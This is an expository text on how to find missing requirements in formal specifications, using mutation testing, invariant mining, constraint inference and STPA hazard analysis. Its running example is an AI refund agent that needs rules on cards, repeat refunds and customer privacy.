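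Ji notes that changing the code and changing the specification can find the same gaps, but chose to change the code because ordinary tests can then help sort the results. If only the specification changes, the tests run on the same code as before, so their outcomes don't change.

### Testing a specification on examples

Another way to detect a weak specification is to test it on correct and incorrect outputs. Shuvendu Lahiri and others have developed this approach for languages such as Dafny. Let *φ(i, o)* be a specification of what output *o* a program may give for input *i*. Let *T* be a set of inputs paired with correct outputs, and *M* a set of inputs paired with outputs that somebody or some tool has made wrong. Then:

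- *Soundness on the tests* is the share of pairs in *T* that *φ* accepts.
- *Completeness on the tests* is the share of pairs in *M* that *φ* rejects.

These shares make soundness and completeness measurable. A specification that accepts everything scores 100% for soundness and 0% for completeness.

The program that should return the elements common to two lists shows how the scores work. Its specification requires that *if* an element is in the result, it is in both lists. For the inputs [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the specification accepts the correct output, [2, 3]. It rejects the wrong output [2, 3, 5] because 5 isn't in both lists. But it accepts two other wrong outputs, [2] and the empty list, because every element they contain is in both lists. It therefore rejects only one of the three wrong outputs, so its completeness on these tests is one third. Replacing "if" with "if and only if"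 fixes the specification by also requiring every common element to appear in the result.

Experts who had inspected the specification by hand labelled it strong, although the weakness is obvious once someone tries the empty list. Two of MutDafny's mutants exposed the weakness, including one that exited the program's loop as soon as it began. When Amaral and colleagues reported the weakness, they learned that other researchers had already detected it.

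In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of testing to a specification's *precondition*, the condition an input must meet before the program runs. They argue that a single mutation score is a poor guide to what needs fixing. In one of their examples, a language model wrote a specification for a Java method that switches letters between uppercase and lowercase and leaves other characters alone. The specification had two faults. It excluded valid inputs such as "+", and it required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so it would have allowed the method to turn "a" into "Q".

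An existing mutation score gave this specification 0.36 and an exact one 0.94. The empty specification got 0.09 rather than 0 because failed safety checks in the mutated code counted as successes. The score ranks the three correctly but doesn't show which part of a specification is wrong. Removing the fault in the precondition raised this specification's score only to 0.39.

Spec-Harness instead gives four scores, for the soundness and completeness of the precondition and of the *postcondition* (the condition on the result). It replaces the method's code with a fixed input and output, then tries to prove that the specification accepts this pair and, separately, that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the tool leaves the pair out, so a weak prover can't distort the score. For the letter-swapping method, the scores would show that the precondition is too strict and the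 postcondition too loose.

The researchers examined 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted. Language models had written about 95% of them, and two older tools had generated the rest. Of these specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% both accepted most correct results and rejected most wrong ones. Such scores can also guide or train the models that write specifications, but they are approximate. Two experienced Java programmers judged whether each of 100 specifications was adequate, and the combined postcondition score agreed with them on 67. That score can miss problems with preconditions, which the tool scores separately.

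### Harmless survivors and the cost of sorting them

Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original. FAST produced one in the Diem code, where a program sets a balance to 0 if a withdrawal is at least the balance and otherwise subtracts the withdrawal. The mutant replaced "at least" with "more than". The two versions take different branches only when the withdrawal equals the balance, and both branches then give 0. No specification could kill this *equivalent mutant* without also rejecting the original code.

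Equivalent mutants were rare in that program but common in MutDafny's sample, where they made up 157 of the 284 survivors the researchers inspected. Another 50 were inconclusive. No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, because whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general. A score below 100% may therefore be the best a specification can achieve, and an engineer can't tell from the score when to stop adding properties.

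Other surviving mutants do change the program's behaviour, but in ways the specification is meant to allow. A specification for a sorting program usually requires a sorted result and leaves the algorithm open. In the Diem code, two survivors changed one of two numbers from 0 to 1 while the other stayed at 0. The specification and the tests depended only on the product, which was still 0. A specification that rejected every such mutant would be little more than a second copy of the code, and programmers would have to rewrite it after every harmless improvement.

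Computing time is another problem. Chockler and colleagues call the simple method of checking each altered model in turn useless in practice. Their faster algorithm reuses sets of states that the model checker has already computed. For s2n, the tests take seconds but the proof takes tens of minutes, and each mutant needs its own proof. MutDafny took 22 minutes per program on average, though many programs took much less.

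People's time may be the tighter limit. Inspecting MutDafny's 284 survivors took one person eight hours. At the same rate, inspecting all 11,035 survivors in methods with postconditions would take about 310 hours. Amaral and colleagues suggest running the tool on each new component as developers write it, so they have only a few survivors to inspect at a time. For the refund agent, with three checks, none of these limits would matter much.

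### Omissions that the code and the specification share

The most serious limitation of mutation is that it cannot reveal a requirement missing from both the specification and the code. It compares the two, so it finds only requirements that the code meets and the specification leaves out. This limitation would remain even if every mutant were easy to check and interpret.

This can make the score misleading. With its original two invariants, the refund agent scored two out of three. If a programmer then deletes the check for earlier refunds, both invariants still hold, and deleting either of the two remaining checks makes the proof fail. The score rises to 100%, although the agent can now refund an order ten times.

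Changes other than deletions can at least draw attention to the card. The code pays the card named in the proposal, and a tool could change it to send every refund to one fixed card. The mutant would survive, and an engineer would notice that the specification places no condition on where the money goes. But the easiest way to kill the mutant is to require that money go to *the card named in the proposal*, which is what the faulty code already does. To find the right rule, the engineer has to ask which card the money should go to.

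Testing on examples has the same difficulty if the examples come from the program. Misu and colleagues get their correct outputs by running a reference implementation that they assume is correct. If the shop used its current, faulty code as the reference, a refund to a stranger's card would count as a correct output. A specification with the rule about cards would reject that output and get a lower soundness score than one without the rule.

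Independent tests help only if their authors thought of the requirement. One of FAST's mutants of s2n reversed a condition so that the program would crash if it ever reached a certain line. Both the proof and the tests still passed, because neither checked the value in question. If the shop's specification, code and tests all came from a list of requirements that didn't mention cards, three separate teams could all omit them.

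Goldberg (2020) presents a second method, in *On Verifying Designs With Incomplete Specification*, that does address requirements the circuit violates. It alters a piece of the circuit's description and uses partial quantifier elimination to generate a property of the altered version. If the original circuit violates this property, the method produces an input that shows the violation. Most such properties are of no interest, but some may resemble a requirement that people forgot and the circuit violates.

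For the refund agent, one alteration would send money to the card that paid for the order instead of the card in the proposal. The resulting property would be *c(r) = k(r)*, which is the missing rule. The current code violates it, so the tool would produce an example in which $40 goes to a stranger's card. The tool would have to try this alteration among many, and it couldn't alter message text, which the refund agent's model doesn't contain. It would also need a way to judge the example. Goldberg assumes a complete informal specification for this and suggests that the designer could take its place. The designer would then have to recognise from the example that the refund went to the wrong card.

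## Can missing invariants be learned from recorded behaviour?

Mutation seldom reveals the rule about cards because the refund agent's code has never enforced it, but the shop's records follow the rule almost perfectly. Several methods search such records for regularities and output them as candidate invariants. These methods don't require anyone to think of the rule in advance, but the records must include the variables it involves.

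### How Daikon proposes invariants

Daikon, the best-known tool of this kind, looks for properties that held whenever a program ran. Ernst, Czeisler and colleagues (2000), in *Quickly Detecting Relevant Program Invariants*, describe how it works:

1. Daikon fills in templates, such as *x = y*, *x ≤ y* and "*x* is constant", with every suitable combination of the program's variables.
2. It reads the recorded values and discards a candidate as soon as one record contradicts it.
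3. For each survivor, it calculates how likely the pattern would be to appear by chance in random data. It reports the candidate only if this probability is below a limit that the user sets.

Suppose the shop's log begins with these refunds:

| Amount, *a* | Order's price, *p* | Card refunded, *c* | Card that paid, *k* | Refunds on this order so far, *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $40 | 4417 | 4417 | 1 |
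| $15 | $60 | 9020 | 9020 | 1 |
| $200 | $200 | 3385 | 3385 | 1 |

The candidate *a = p* fits the first refund but not the second, so Daikon discards it. Daikon keeps *a ≤ p*, which the shop has already proved. It also keeps *n = 1*, the one-refund rule, and *c = k*, the rule about cards. But it keeps *a ≤ 200* too, because it takes the constants in its templates from the data and no refund in the log is larger than 200.

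The chance test guards against patterns that appear by chance in small samples. One candidate invariant might be "no refund happens on a Sunday". If refunds were spread evenly over the week, each would have a 6/7 probability of falling on another day, and three refunds would all do so 63% of the time. With a limit of 1%, Daikon would report this pattern only after 30 refunds, none of them on a Sunday.

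On a set of small textbook programs, Daikon started with 275,162 candidate invariants. The recorded values contradicted 272,454 of them, and the chance test removed 1,983. Daikon dropped another 207 because they followed from other invariants, and reported the remaining 518. The textbook's formal specification had wrongly omitted at least one of these, the condition that a variable *N* equals the length of a list. The program, which adds up the numbers in the list, works only if this condition holds.

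Other reported invariants are accidents of the data. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, describe a stack, a structure that stores items in order, for which Daikon reported that no stored item was ever empty. The program allowed empty items, but the tests never stored one. The $200 limit could arise the same way if the log came from a season when the shop sold nothing more expensive. More records from that season would make the rule look more certain, because the chance test can rule out coincidence but can't detect that all the records were shaped by the same cause.

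A verifier can help sort the candidates. It would prove the one-refund rule, since the code makes that check, and the shop could add the rule to the specification immediately. It would fail to prove the rule about cards, which shows that the agent's good record depends on its customers rather than its code. But it would also fail to prove the $200 limit and the rule about Sundays. An engineer would then have three candidates that the log supports but the code doesn't enforce, and only the rule about cards matters for safety.

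Daikon can find only invariants that its templates and variables can express. It had 75 templates by 2007, and users could add more, but somebody has to think of each one. Language models have fewer such restrictions, and *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that conditions written by language models caught real bugs that Daikon had missed. Daikon still cannot find a secrecy invariant, because the shop's log contains no message text and a leak shows only when somebody compares runs.

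### Rules about the order of events

Tools can also search a log for rules about sequences of events, such as "the customer confirms before the agent pays". The general name for this work, *specification mining*, comes from a 2002 paper by Glenn Ammons, Rastislav Bodík and James Larus.

Suppose the log contains these events in order: request, confirm, pay, request, refuse, request, confirm, pay. A tool might test the template "every *B* has its own earlier *A*" on each ordered pair of event types. The rule holds when *A* is *confirm* and *B* is *pay*. The rule that every request leads to a payment fails because the agent refuses the second request. Four event types give only 12 ordered pairs to test, but the number of possible patterns grows quickly with their length.

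In their survey of related tools, Ernst and colleagues describe IODINE, which looked for patterns in hardware designs, such as matching requests and acknowledgements, and was used on part of a dual-core processor. Other tools use the log to infer a diagram of states and permitted transitions instead of a list of separate rules.

Discarding a rule at its first counterexample works badly if the log contains mistakes. Perracotta, which Jinlin Yang and colleagues published in 2006, therefore accepts a rule that holds in a large enough share of the recorded sequences. The same tolerance would help with the rule about cards, *c = k*. If 12 refunds in 1,000 went to a different card, Daikon would discard the rule, while a tolerant tool would report that it held 98.8% of the time, and an engineer could look up the 12 exceptions.

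Some of those customers may have had an expired card, and others may have been thieves. The log records a completed refund in both cases, so somebody at the shop has to judge which refunds were legitimate. If the log also recorded whether the original card was still open, Daikon could report the rule "if the card that paid is open, the refund goes to it", provided no refund to a thief had broken it.

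### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Daikon's chance test compares the records with random data. Two random card numbers almost never match, so even three refunds with matching cards make *c = k* look significant. But people don't choose cards at random, so a more informative test would compare the records with what people would have done with the same goal but no such rule.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build this comparison into a method for learning constraints. They assume that the demonstrators try to maximise a known reward *R* while obeying unknown constraints. Without constraints, the probability of a run *ξ* is proportional to *exp(R(ξ))*, so people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes. A constraint *C* gives the runs it forbids a probability of zero and divides their share among the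 rest. For a set *D* of *N* independent demonstrations, the likelihood is:

*P(D | C) = (1 / Z(C)ᴺ) × ∏ exp(R(ξ)) 1_C(ξ)*

The product covers every demonstration *ξ* in *D*. *1_C(ξ)* is 1 if *C* permits *ξ* and 0 if it doesn't, and *Z(C)* is the sum of *exp(R(ξ))* over the runs that *C* permits.

If any demonstration breaks a constraint, the product is zero and that constraint is ruled out. Among the remaining constraints, the likelihood is highest for the one with the smallest *Z(C)*, which is the one that forbids the most behaviour expected of an unconstrained person. Forbidding a share *q* of that behaviour multiplies *Z* by 1 − *q* and the likelihood by *1/(1 − q)ᴺ*.

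Suppose the shop's staff handled refunds before the agent did, and customers asked for 30% of refunds to go to a different card. If we model the staff as wanting only to please customers, we expect them to grant these requests. In 20 demonstrations, however, every refund went to the card that paid. Without a rule, the chance of this is *0.7²⁰*, or about 0.0008. Adding the rule "refund to the card that paid" to the model makes the demonstrations about 1,250 times as likely, so this rule is a strong candidate for the shop's missing rule.

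The number of combinations of constraints grows exponentially, so the algorithm is greedy. It starts with no constraints and, in each round, adds the one that forbids the most remaining expected behaviour without contradicting a demonstration. It stops when the next constraint would improve the fit too little. Scobee and Sastry measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the observed frequencies. A constraint that forbids a share *q* of the expected behaviour reduces this divergence by *−ln(1 − q)*.

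The main experiments used a threshold of 0.1. The rule about cards improves the fit by 0.36, so the algorithm adds it. If the model predicts that 5% of the remaining refunds will exceed $200 but the demonstrations include none, a $200 limit improves the fit by only 0.05, so the algorithm stops before adding it.

If the candidates were unrestricted, the most likely constraint would forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do. The threshold prevents this, but it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. The rule about cards would also pass after two demonstrations, although the chance of seeing no other card in two refunds is 49%. Scobee and Sastry found high rates of false constraints when they combined fewer than ten demonstrations with a very low threshold.

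In another test of the method, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm correctly inferred the obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three empty squares as forbidden. In a simulation, it missed a forbidden diagonal move because anyone trying to reach the goal would have had little reason to make that move.

### Different rules can explain the same behaviour

The evidence for the rule about cards depends on the prediction of 30%. If customers ask for another card only 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that 20 refunds in a row will go to the original card even without a rule. Most of the shop's traffic is like this. We would expect the same records if the shop had a rule, if customers preferred their own card, or if staff found it quicker to use the card already on the screen.

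The difficulty is an old one in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to work out a person's goals from their behaviour. As Scobee and Sastry note, infinitely many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, under which any behaviour is as good as any other. Their method avoids this problem by assuming that the reward is already known, and a wrong reward can therefore produce a wrong constraint. (Inverse reward design takes another approach, treating the objective that designers wrote as evidence about what they wanted.)

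Demonstrations are most useful when obeying the rule puts the demonstrator at a disadvantage. An employee who refuses an insistent customer's request to send a refund to a different card, and gets a bad rating for it, provides better evidence of a rule than any number of routine refunds.

Even a known reward and unlimited demonstrations aren't always enough to identify the constraint. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a driver crossing a forest. Let *F* be the set of states in which the car has hit a tree. The *backward reachable tube* of *F* also includes the states from which a crash is inevitable, such as travelling fast one metre from a trunk.

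Safe demonstrations can't show whether the driver's rule is to stay out of *F* or out of the tube. The tube contains *F*, so a driver who avoids the tube also avoids *F*. A driver who always avoids *F* must also avoid the tube, because entering it makes hitting a tree inevitable. The two rules therefore permit the same driving, and the best driving under one is also the best under the other.

Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, constraint learning returns the tube. This can be useful because a controller must act before a crash becomes unavoidable. But the tube depends on the vehicle. A car with poor steering has a larger tube than an agile one, so a constraint learned from the first would restrict the second unnecessarily.

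The refund agent has a similar problem if a payment takes an hour to arrive and nobody can recall it. The harm occurs when the money reaches a stranger's card, but it becomes inevitable when the agent sends the instruction. If the shop later moves to a payment service that allows recalls, a rule learned from the old records will forbid instructions that the shop could now safely correct.

The proof also assumes that the demonstrators sometimes visit every safe state. The procedure labels any safe state they never visit as forbidden. Many shops allow a refund to a new card after the old one has expired, but 20 demonstrations might well include no customer who needs this. Under the learned rule, such a customer would get no refund. If the demonstrations did include one, Scobee and Sastry's method would reject the simple rule about cards, and it could learn the exception only if somebody had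 given it a feature for expired cards.

### Learning constraints without unsafe examples

Later work removed some of the early restrictions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to systems in which the same action can have different results. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also started from Scobee and Sastry's formula, and its title became the name of a field that usually represents constraints with neural networks. Many of these methods learn by trying actions in the environment, and may violate the constraint they are meant to discover.

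Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by generating the unsafe examples in simulation. Their program learns how the system moves from safe demonstrations. It then makes small changes to the expert's actions, simulates the results and keeps the versions that earn more reward than the original. If the expert chose the best permitted actions, any better alternative must have been forbidden, so the program treats these versions as probable violations.

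In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the forbidden region that the program inferred and the real one averaged 0.707, measured as the area in both regions divided by the area in either. The main earlier method scored 0.425, although it also had data that could include violations. On five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the new constraints committed 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than policies trained with the earlier method's constraints. The robots still broke the real constraints, and on one task they did so in about 15 of every 1,000 steps.

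The method needs a known reward and nearly perfect experts. Suppose customers would like partial refunds, but the shop's staff never offer them because the form is tedious. Because nobody took this better option, the program would wrongly infer that partial refunds were forbidden.

### Rules drawn from attacks and incidents

Most of these methods learn from behaviour that people presume to be safe. Attacks are examples of unsafe behaviour, and there are many recorded attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. A contract can check an invariant during each transaction and cancel the transaction if the invariant fails.

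*Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (Chen, 2024) presents Trace2Inv, a tool that fills in invariant templates using a contract's past transactions. On 42 contracts that had suffered 27 exploits, the best single kind of invariant blocked 18 of the exploits, and combinations blocked up to 23. The lowest false alarm rate was 0.28%, which for the refund agent would mean 280 wrongly blocked refunds in every 100,000.

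Even accidental rules can be useful for this purpose. If past requests happened never to exceed $200, a limit of $200 would still stop a thief who asked for $5,000, though not one who asked for $200 at a time.

For *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently wrote an invariant to block each of 28 real exploits. They had up to eight hours per case and access to reports on what had gone wrong. All 28 invariants worked, though the researchers accepted an invariant only if it stopped the attack. The invariants also disrupted normal use very little, which is more informative. When the researchers replayed 108,637 earlier transactions, only 1.4% behaved differently.

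Three automatic tools together recovered just two of the 28 invariants, which suggests that people who know how an attack worked can find rules that these tools don't. The tools' low recovery rate doesn't contradict Chen's results, since Trace2Inv wasn't among the three and blocking an attack is easier than recovering a particular invariant.

For AI agents, the records often include human judgements. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises an expert's safety rules using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The program collects the runs that the current rules misclassify, finds conditions that distinguish the safe runs from the unsafe ones, tries small edits to the rules and keeps the best. For example, it can change a ban on deleting files to exempt temporary files.

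On 291 runs, the rules revised by AutoSpec reached F1 scores of 0.98 for coding agents and 0.93 for household robots. The F1 score combines the share of flagged runs that are unsafe with the share of unsafe runs that the rules flag, and a perfect score is 1. AutoSpec can only build rules from conditions defined in advance, and it had 16 to 24 of these in each area. If a shop's staff labelled a refund to a new card as safe, for example, AutoSpec could add an exception for expired cards only if "the card has expired" were already one of its conditions.

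In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) automate more of the response to an incident. Their system detects the incident, guides the agent through containing the damage, and then has a language model write a rule to block similar incidents. They report that these rules can be nearly as effective as rules that developers write.

Rare disasters are much harder to learn from. Suppose a disaster would happen in one run in 1,000 without a safeguard. The chance that a system with no safeguard would avoid it in every run falls below 1% only after about 4,600 runs, or about 4.6 million if the disaster would happen once in a million runs. An incident provides stronger evidence, but only after the harm has occurred.

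In April 2018, attackers exploited the BeautyChain contract. Bobadilla and colleagues put the loss at about $900 million. The contract multiplied an amount by the number of recipients, and the product was too large to store, so it wrapped around to a small number. One line of code limiting the amount would have prevented this. In the same month, another contract, SmartMesh, lost about $140 million to a similar error. A general rule against such overflows, learned from one theft, might have prevented the other, but not the theft it was learned from.

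## How do engineers look for hazards that no document mentions?

Neither mutation nor the shop's log can reveal the rule about secrecy. Engineers in aviation, spaceflight and the chemical industry use another method, *hazard analysis*, in which they list the harms they want to avoid and work backwards to what the system could do to cause them. They need no code or records, so they can begin when the system is only a rough design.

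NASA has long used two kinds of analysis to look for hazards, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). In one, engineers start from each component and work out what happens if it fails. In the other, they start from a hazard and look for conditions that could cause it, including those in the environment or in how the crew uses the machine.

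Starting from failures would not help the refund agent's shop, because nothing fails when the agent refunds the same order ten times. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a real example of harm without failure. A car rental company in Washington state installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took these cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the devices, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks removed the cars.

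### STPA on the refund agent

The handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. STPA treats an accident as a failure to control a system's behaviour, whether or not any part has broken.

Analysts begin with *losses*, which are outcomes that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. They list the stakeholders, work out what each one values and turn each value into a loss. The refund agent's stakeholders are the shop, the customer who wants a refund and all the other customers. The shop or a customer could lose money, and a customer's private information could leak. The leak is on the list only because the analysts counted the other customers as stakeholders, although they take no part in the conversation.

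A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. It should be something the designers can influence. The designers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind, for instance, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes. The refund agent has three main hazards:

- **H1:** Money has gone to somebody the shop didn't owe.
- **H2:** A customer hasn't received money that the shop owes.
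- **H3:** A customer has received another customer's private details.

The analysts then draw the *control structure*, a diagram in which commands point down and feedback points up. In the refund agent's diagram, the language model sends proposals to the code, which checks them and sends the command "issue refund" to the payment service. The language model also sends messages directly to customers, without any check. Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing the diagram can make such flaws obvious.

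Next, the analysts look for *unsafe control actions*. STPA distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and each depends on the context. The table gives a context for each way in which the refund agent's two commands could lead to a hazard:

| | Issue refund | Send message |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | The customer has returned the goods (H2) | The customer must confirm her card before the agent can pay her (H2) |
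| The controller gives the command | The order has already had a refund, or the card isn't the one that paid (H1) | The text contains another customer's details (H3) |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The goods haven't come back yet (H1) | The deadline for claiming the refund has passed (H2) |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable, because a payment has no duration | The text breaks off before the instructions for claiming the refund (H2) |

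All three missing properties appear in the second row. The analysts found the one about secrecy because they had to ask when sending a message would be harmful, which no earlier method required. They then reversed the unsafe action to get the constraint that the language model must not send a message containing another customer's details.

The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. A controller may break down, follow a flawed procedure, receive an unsafe command from another controller or rely on a false assumption about the world. For example, the language model might search for orders by surname, receive the records of everyone called Garcia and quote from the wrong one. Or Ana might claim to be Ben, and the model might accept her claim.

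Scenarios also cover safe commands that go wrong after they are sent. Suppose the payment service pays a refund but its confirmation gets lost. If the code records only confirmed refunds, it will treat the order as not yet refunded and pay again, even though the one-refund check works as its programmer intended.

### From a finding to a formula

To write the secrecy constraint formally, the shop adds messages to its model. For each message *m*, let *to(m)* be the customer it is addressed to, and *about(m)* the set of customers whose private details it contains. The requirement is:

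*about(m) ⊆ {to(m)}* for every message *m*

The verifier will now reject the agent, because the proof assumes that the language model may write anything, including Ben's address in a message to Ana. A program that reliably works out *about(m)* from the text would be hard to write, but the surname scenario suggests an easier repair. If the code gives the language model only the records of the customer it is serving, the model can't copy other customers' details from the records. The proof must then assume that the model has no other source of those details, such as memory of an earlier conversation.

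The formula doesn't cover the whole hazard that led to it, because Ana could still infer Ben's large refund from a refusal. Preventing that would require the rule that compares different runs.

Abdulkhaleq's doctoral dissertation connects STPA to formal methods more generally. Its approach is to derive software safety requirements with STPA, verify them formally, and generate tests from the results.

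### Guide words and checklists

Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed an older method, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in the 1960s. A team goes through a plant's design and combines each quantity, such as the flow in a pipe, with guide words. The basic ones are *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse* and *other than*. "More flow" might mean a tank overflows, so the team looks for causes and consequences.

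The guide words can also help engineers find the refund agent's gaps. "More refunds" suggests the ten refunds on one order, and "other than the intended card" suggests the stranger's card. "As well as" is useful for messages, since a reply could contain Ben's address as well as the answer to Ana's question. But engineers using HAZOP look for deviations from what the designers intended, so they would miss what Ana can infer from a refusal, because the designers intended the agent to refuse her.

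For software that controls physical equipment, engineers can also use a checklist of typical omissions. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991), in *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, define criteria for finding errors in a specification by looking only at the software's behaviour as an outsider would observe it. Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory put such criteria into plain English as 16 questions, which appear in Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues' *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*. Five of the requirements behind them are:

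- The specification gives a response to out-of-range values for every input.
- If an expected input doesn't arrive, the specification says how long the software waits, when the wait begins and when a late input can no longer change the output.
- Each input has an earliest time at which the software accepts it and a latest time at which the data still counts as valid.
- The software uses all the data it receives from the sensors. If it doesn't, the specification has probably left out a function.
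- Where appropriate, the software compares the actual effects of its outputs with the effects it predicted.

The order record shows which card paid, but the code never uses this information. The question about unused data would lead an engineer to ask what it is for, and so to find the rule about cards. The question about missing inputs reveals the lost confirmation from the payment service. A tool could check some of the criteria automatically, including the requirement in the University of Washington's *Whence formulae?* that every state have a transition for every possible input, including timeouts.

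None of the checklist's 16 questions is about what people might learn from an output, so it would miss the secrecy rule. The checklist suits gaps that recur in many control systems, while hazard analysis can find gaps specific to one system. Engineers often combine the two methods. In *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family*, Lutz, Helmer and colleagues analysed the requirements for a family of aircraft displays using an extended checklist and searches forwards and backwards from hazards.

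### How much do these methods find?

In 1993, Lutz showed why requirements deserve this attention by analysing software errors that engineers had found while testing two spacecraft. She classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. She traced each one to a human mistake, then to a weakness in the development process. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a blog post about the study, missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that came from failing to recognise what was required. Poor communication between teams, rather than within them, caused the great majority of errors at the interfaces between components.

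Missing requirements have also caused accidents. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in spaceflight and aviation. Extra code could have prevented 22 of them (40%). Prokop judged that nine (16%) were "unknown-unknowns", which nobody could have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort. So at least 13 of the 22 were discoverable in her view, though both judgements are subjective and benefit from hindsight.

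The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is one of the incidents in which code was missing. Leveson and Thomas explain that sensors on its legs were meant to detect the landing so that the software could shut down the engines, but the sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody put them in the software requirements. The software treated them as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In STPA's terms, the controller gave the command "stop engines" in the wrong context because its process model was wrong about where the spacecraft was.

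An accident is easy to fit into STPA's categories afterwards, so this example doesn't show that analysts would have found the problem in advance. Leveson and Thomas write that, in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many others, at much lower cost. They also report cases in which the analysts didn't know that an accident had already happened, and only those using STPA found its cause. That is a strong design, since the analysts couldn't work backwards from the answer. But their handbook gives no counts, and they have an interest in the method's success.

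Other studies had more mixed results. In 2015, Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner published a controlled experiment in which 21 students applied STPA and two older methods to a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took these inexperienced analysts longer. In 2019, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from component failures. The two methods gave similar results on a car's collision avoidance system.

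These comparisons show which method found more hazards, but not how many both methods missed, because nobody has a complete list to check them against.

STPA has only recently been applied to AI agents, and the applications published so far mainly demonstrate the method. Simon Mylius (2025) applied it to a published safety argument about an AI agent that might leak sensitive information from the company using it. He listed unsafe control actions, worked out loss scenarios for some of them and concluded that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis might miss. Aarya Doshi and colleagues (2026) propose using STPA to find hazards in how agents use tools, then turning the results into enforceable rules about data flow and the order of tool calls. The refund agent's secrecy rule could be developed in the same way.

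### When can the search stop?

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA's four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, meaning that any unsafe command fits one of them. Analysts can still fail to think of a context in which a command is unsafe. For example, "The text contains another customer's details" fits the table, but somebody has to think of it first. The analysts also choose the losses. If they had left out leaks of private information, they could have done the rest of the analysis without error and still missed H3, unless somebody noticed a harmful message that matched none of the listed hazards. The handbook treats such an unmatched action as a sign that a hazard may be missing.

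Which hazards engineers find depends on who does the analysis. Thomas's *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) presents a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help new practitioners who may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. The added structure makes blanks in the analysis easier to see, but nobody knows how many categories are missing altogether. Rozier's *Specification* lists as largely open the question of how to know when one is "done" extracting specifications. Lutz and Mikulski's *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004) reports that engineers of complex systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements during deployment and beyond.

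One way to estimate what remains comes from biologists who count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards in the refund agent and a second team, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, there are 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so five remain. In general, if the teams find *n₁* and *n₂* hazards with *m* in common, the estimate is:

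*N = n₁ × n₂ / m*

This *capture-recapture* estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 40 hazards, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 obvious ones but a 10% chance of finding each of 20 obscure ones. On average, each team finds 20 hazards, 16.4 hazards are on both lists, and the teams find 23.6 between them. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24.4, so the teams would conclude that about one hazard remains when about 16 do.

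Evidence from software suggests that this problem is serious. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues tested such estimates on software inspections and found that they could be far too low when there were few inspectors. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant and colleagues in which programmers wrote several versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs substantially more often than independent programs would have. Two teams that start from the same description of the refund agent, which contains no message text, may likewise both overlook secrecy. A large overlap between the two lists is therefore only weak evidence that the search is nearly finished, though if the lists barely overlap, many hazards probably remain.

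ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without any fault, including those due to an incomplete specification. It divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers redesign the system to handle known hazardous scenarios, and look for unknown ones through varied simulations, long test drives and monitoring after release. The standard doesn't require them to find every hazardous scenario, but they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

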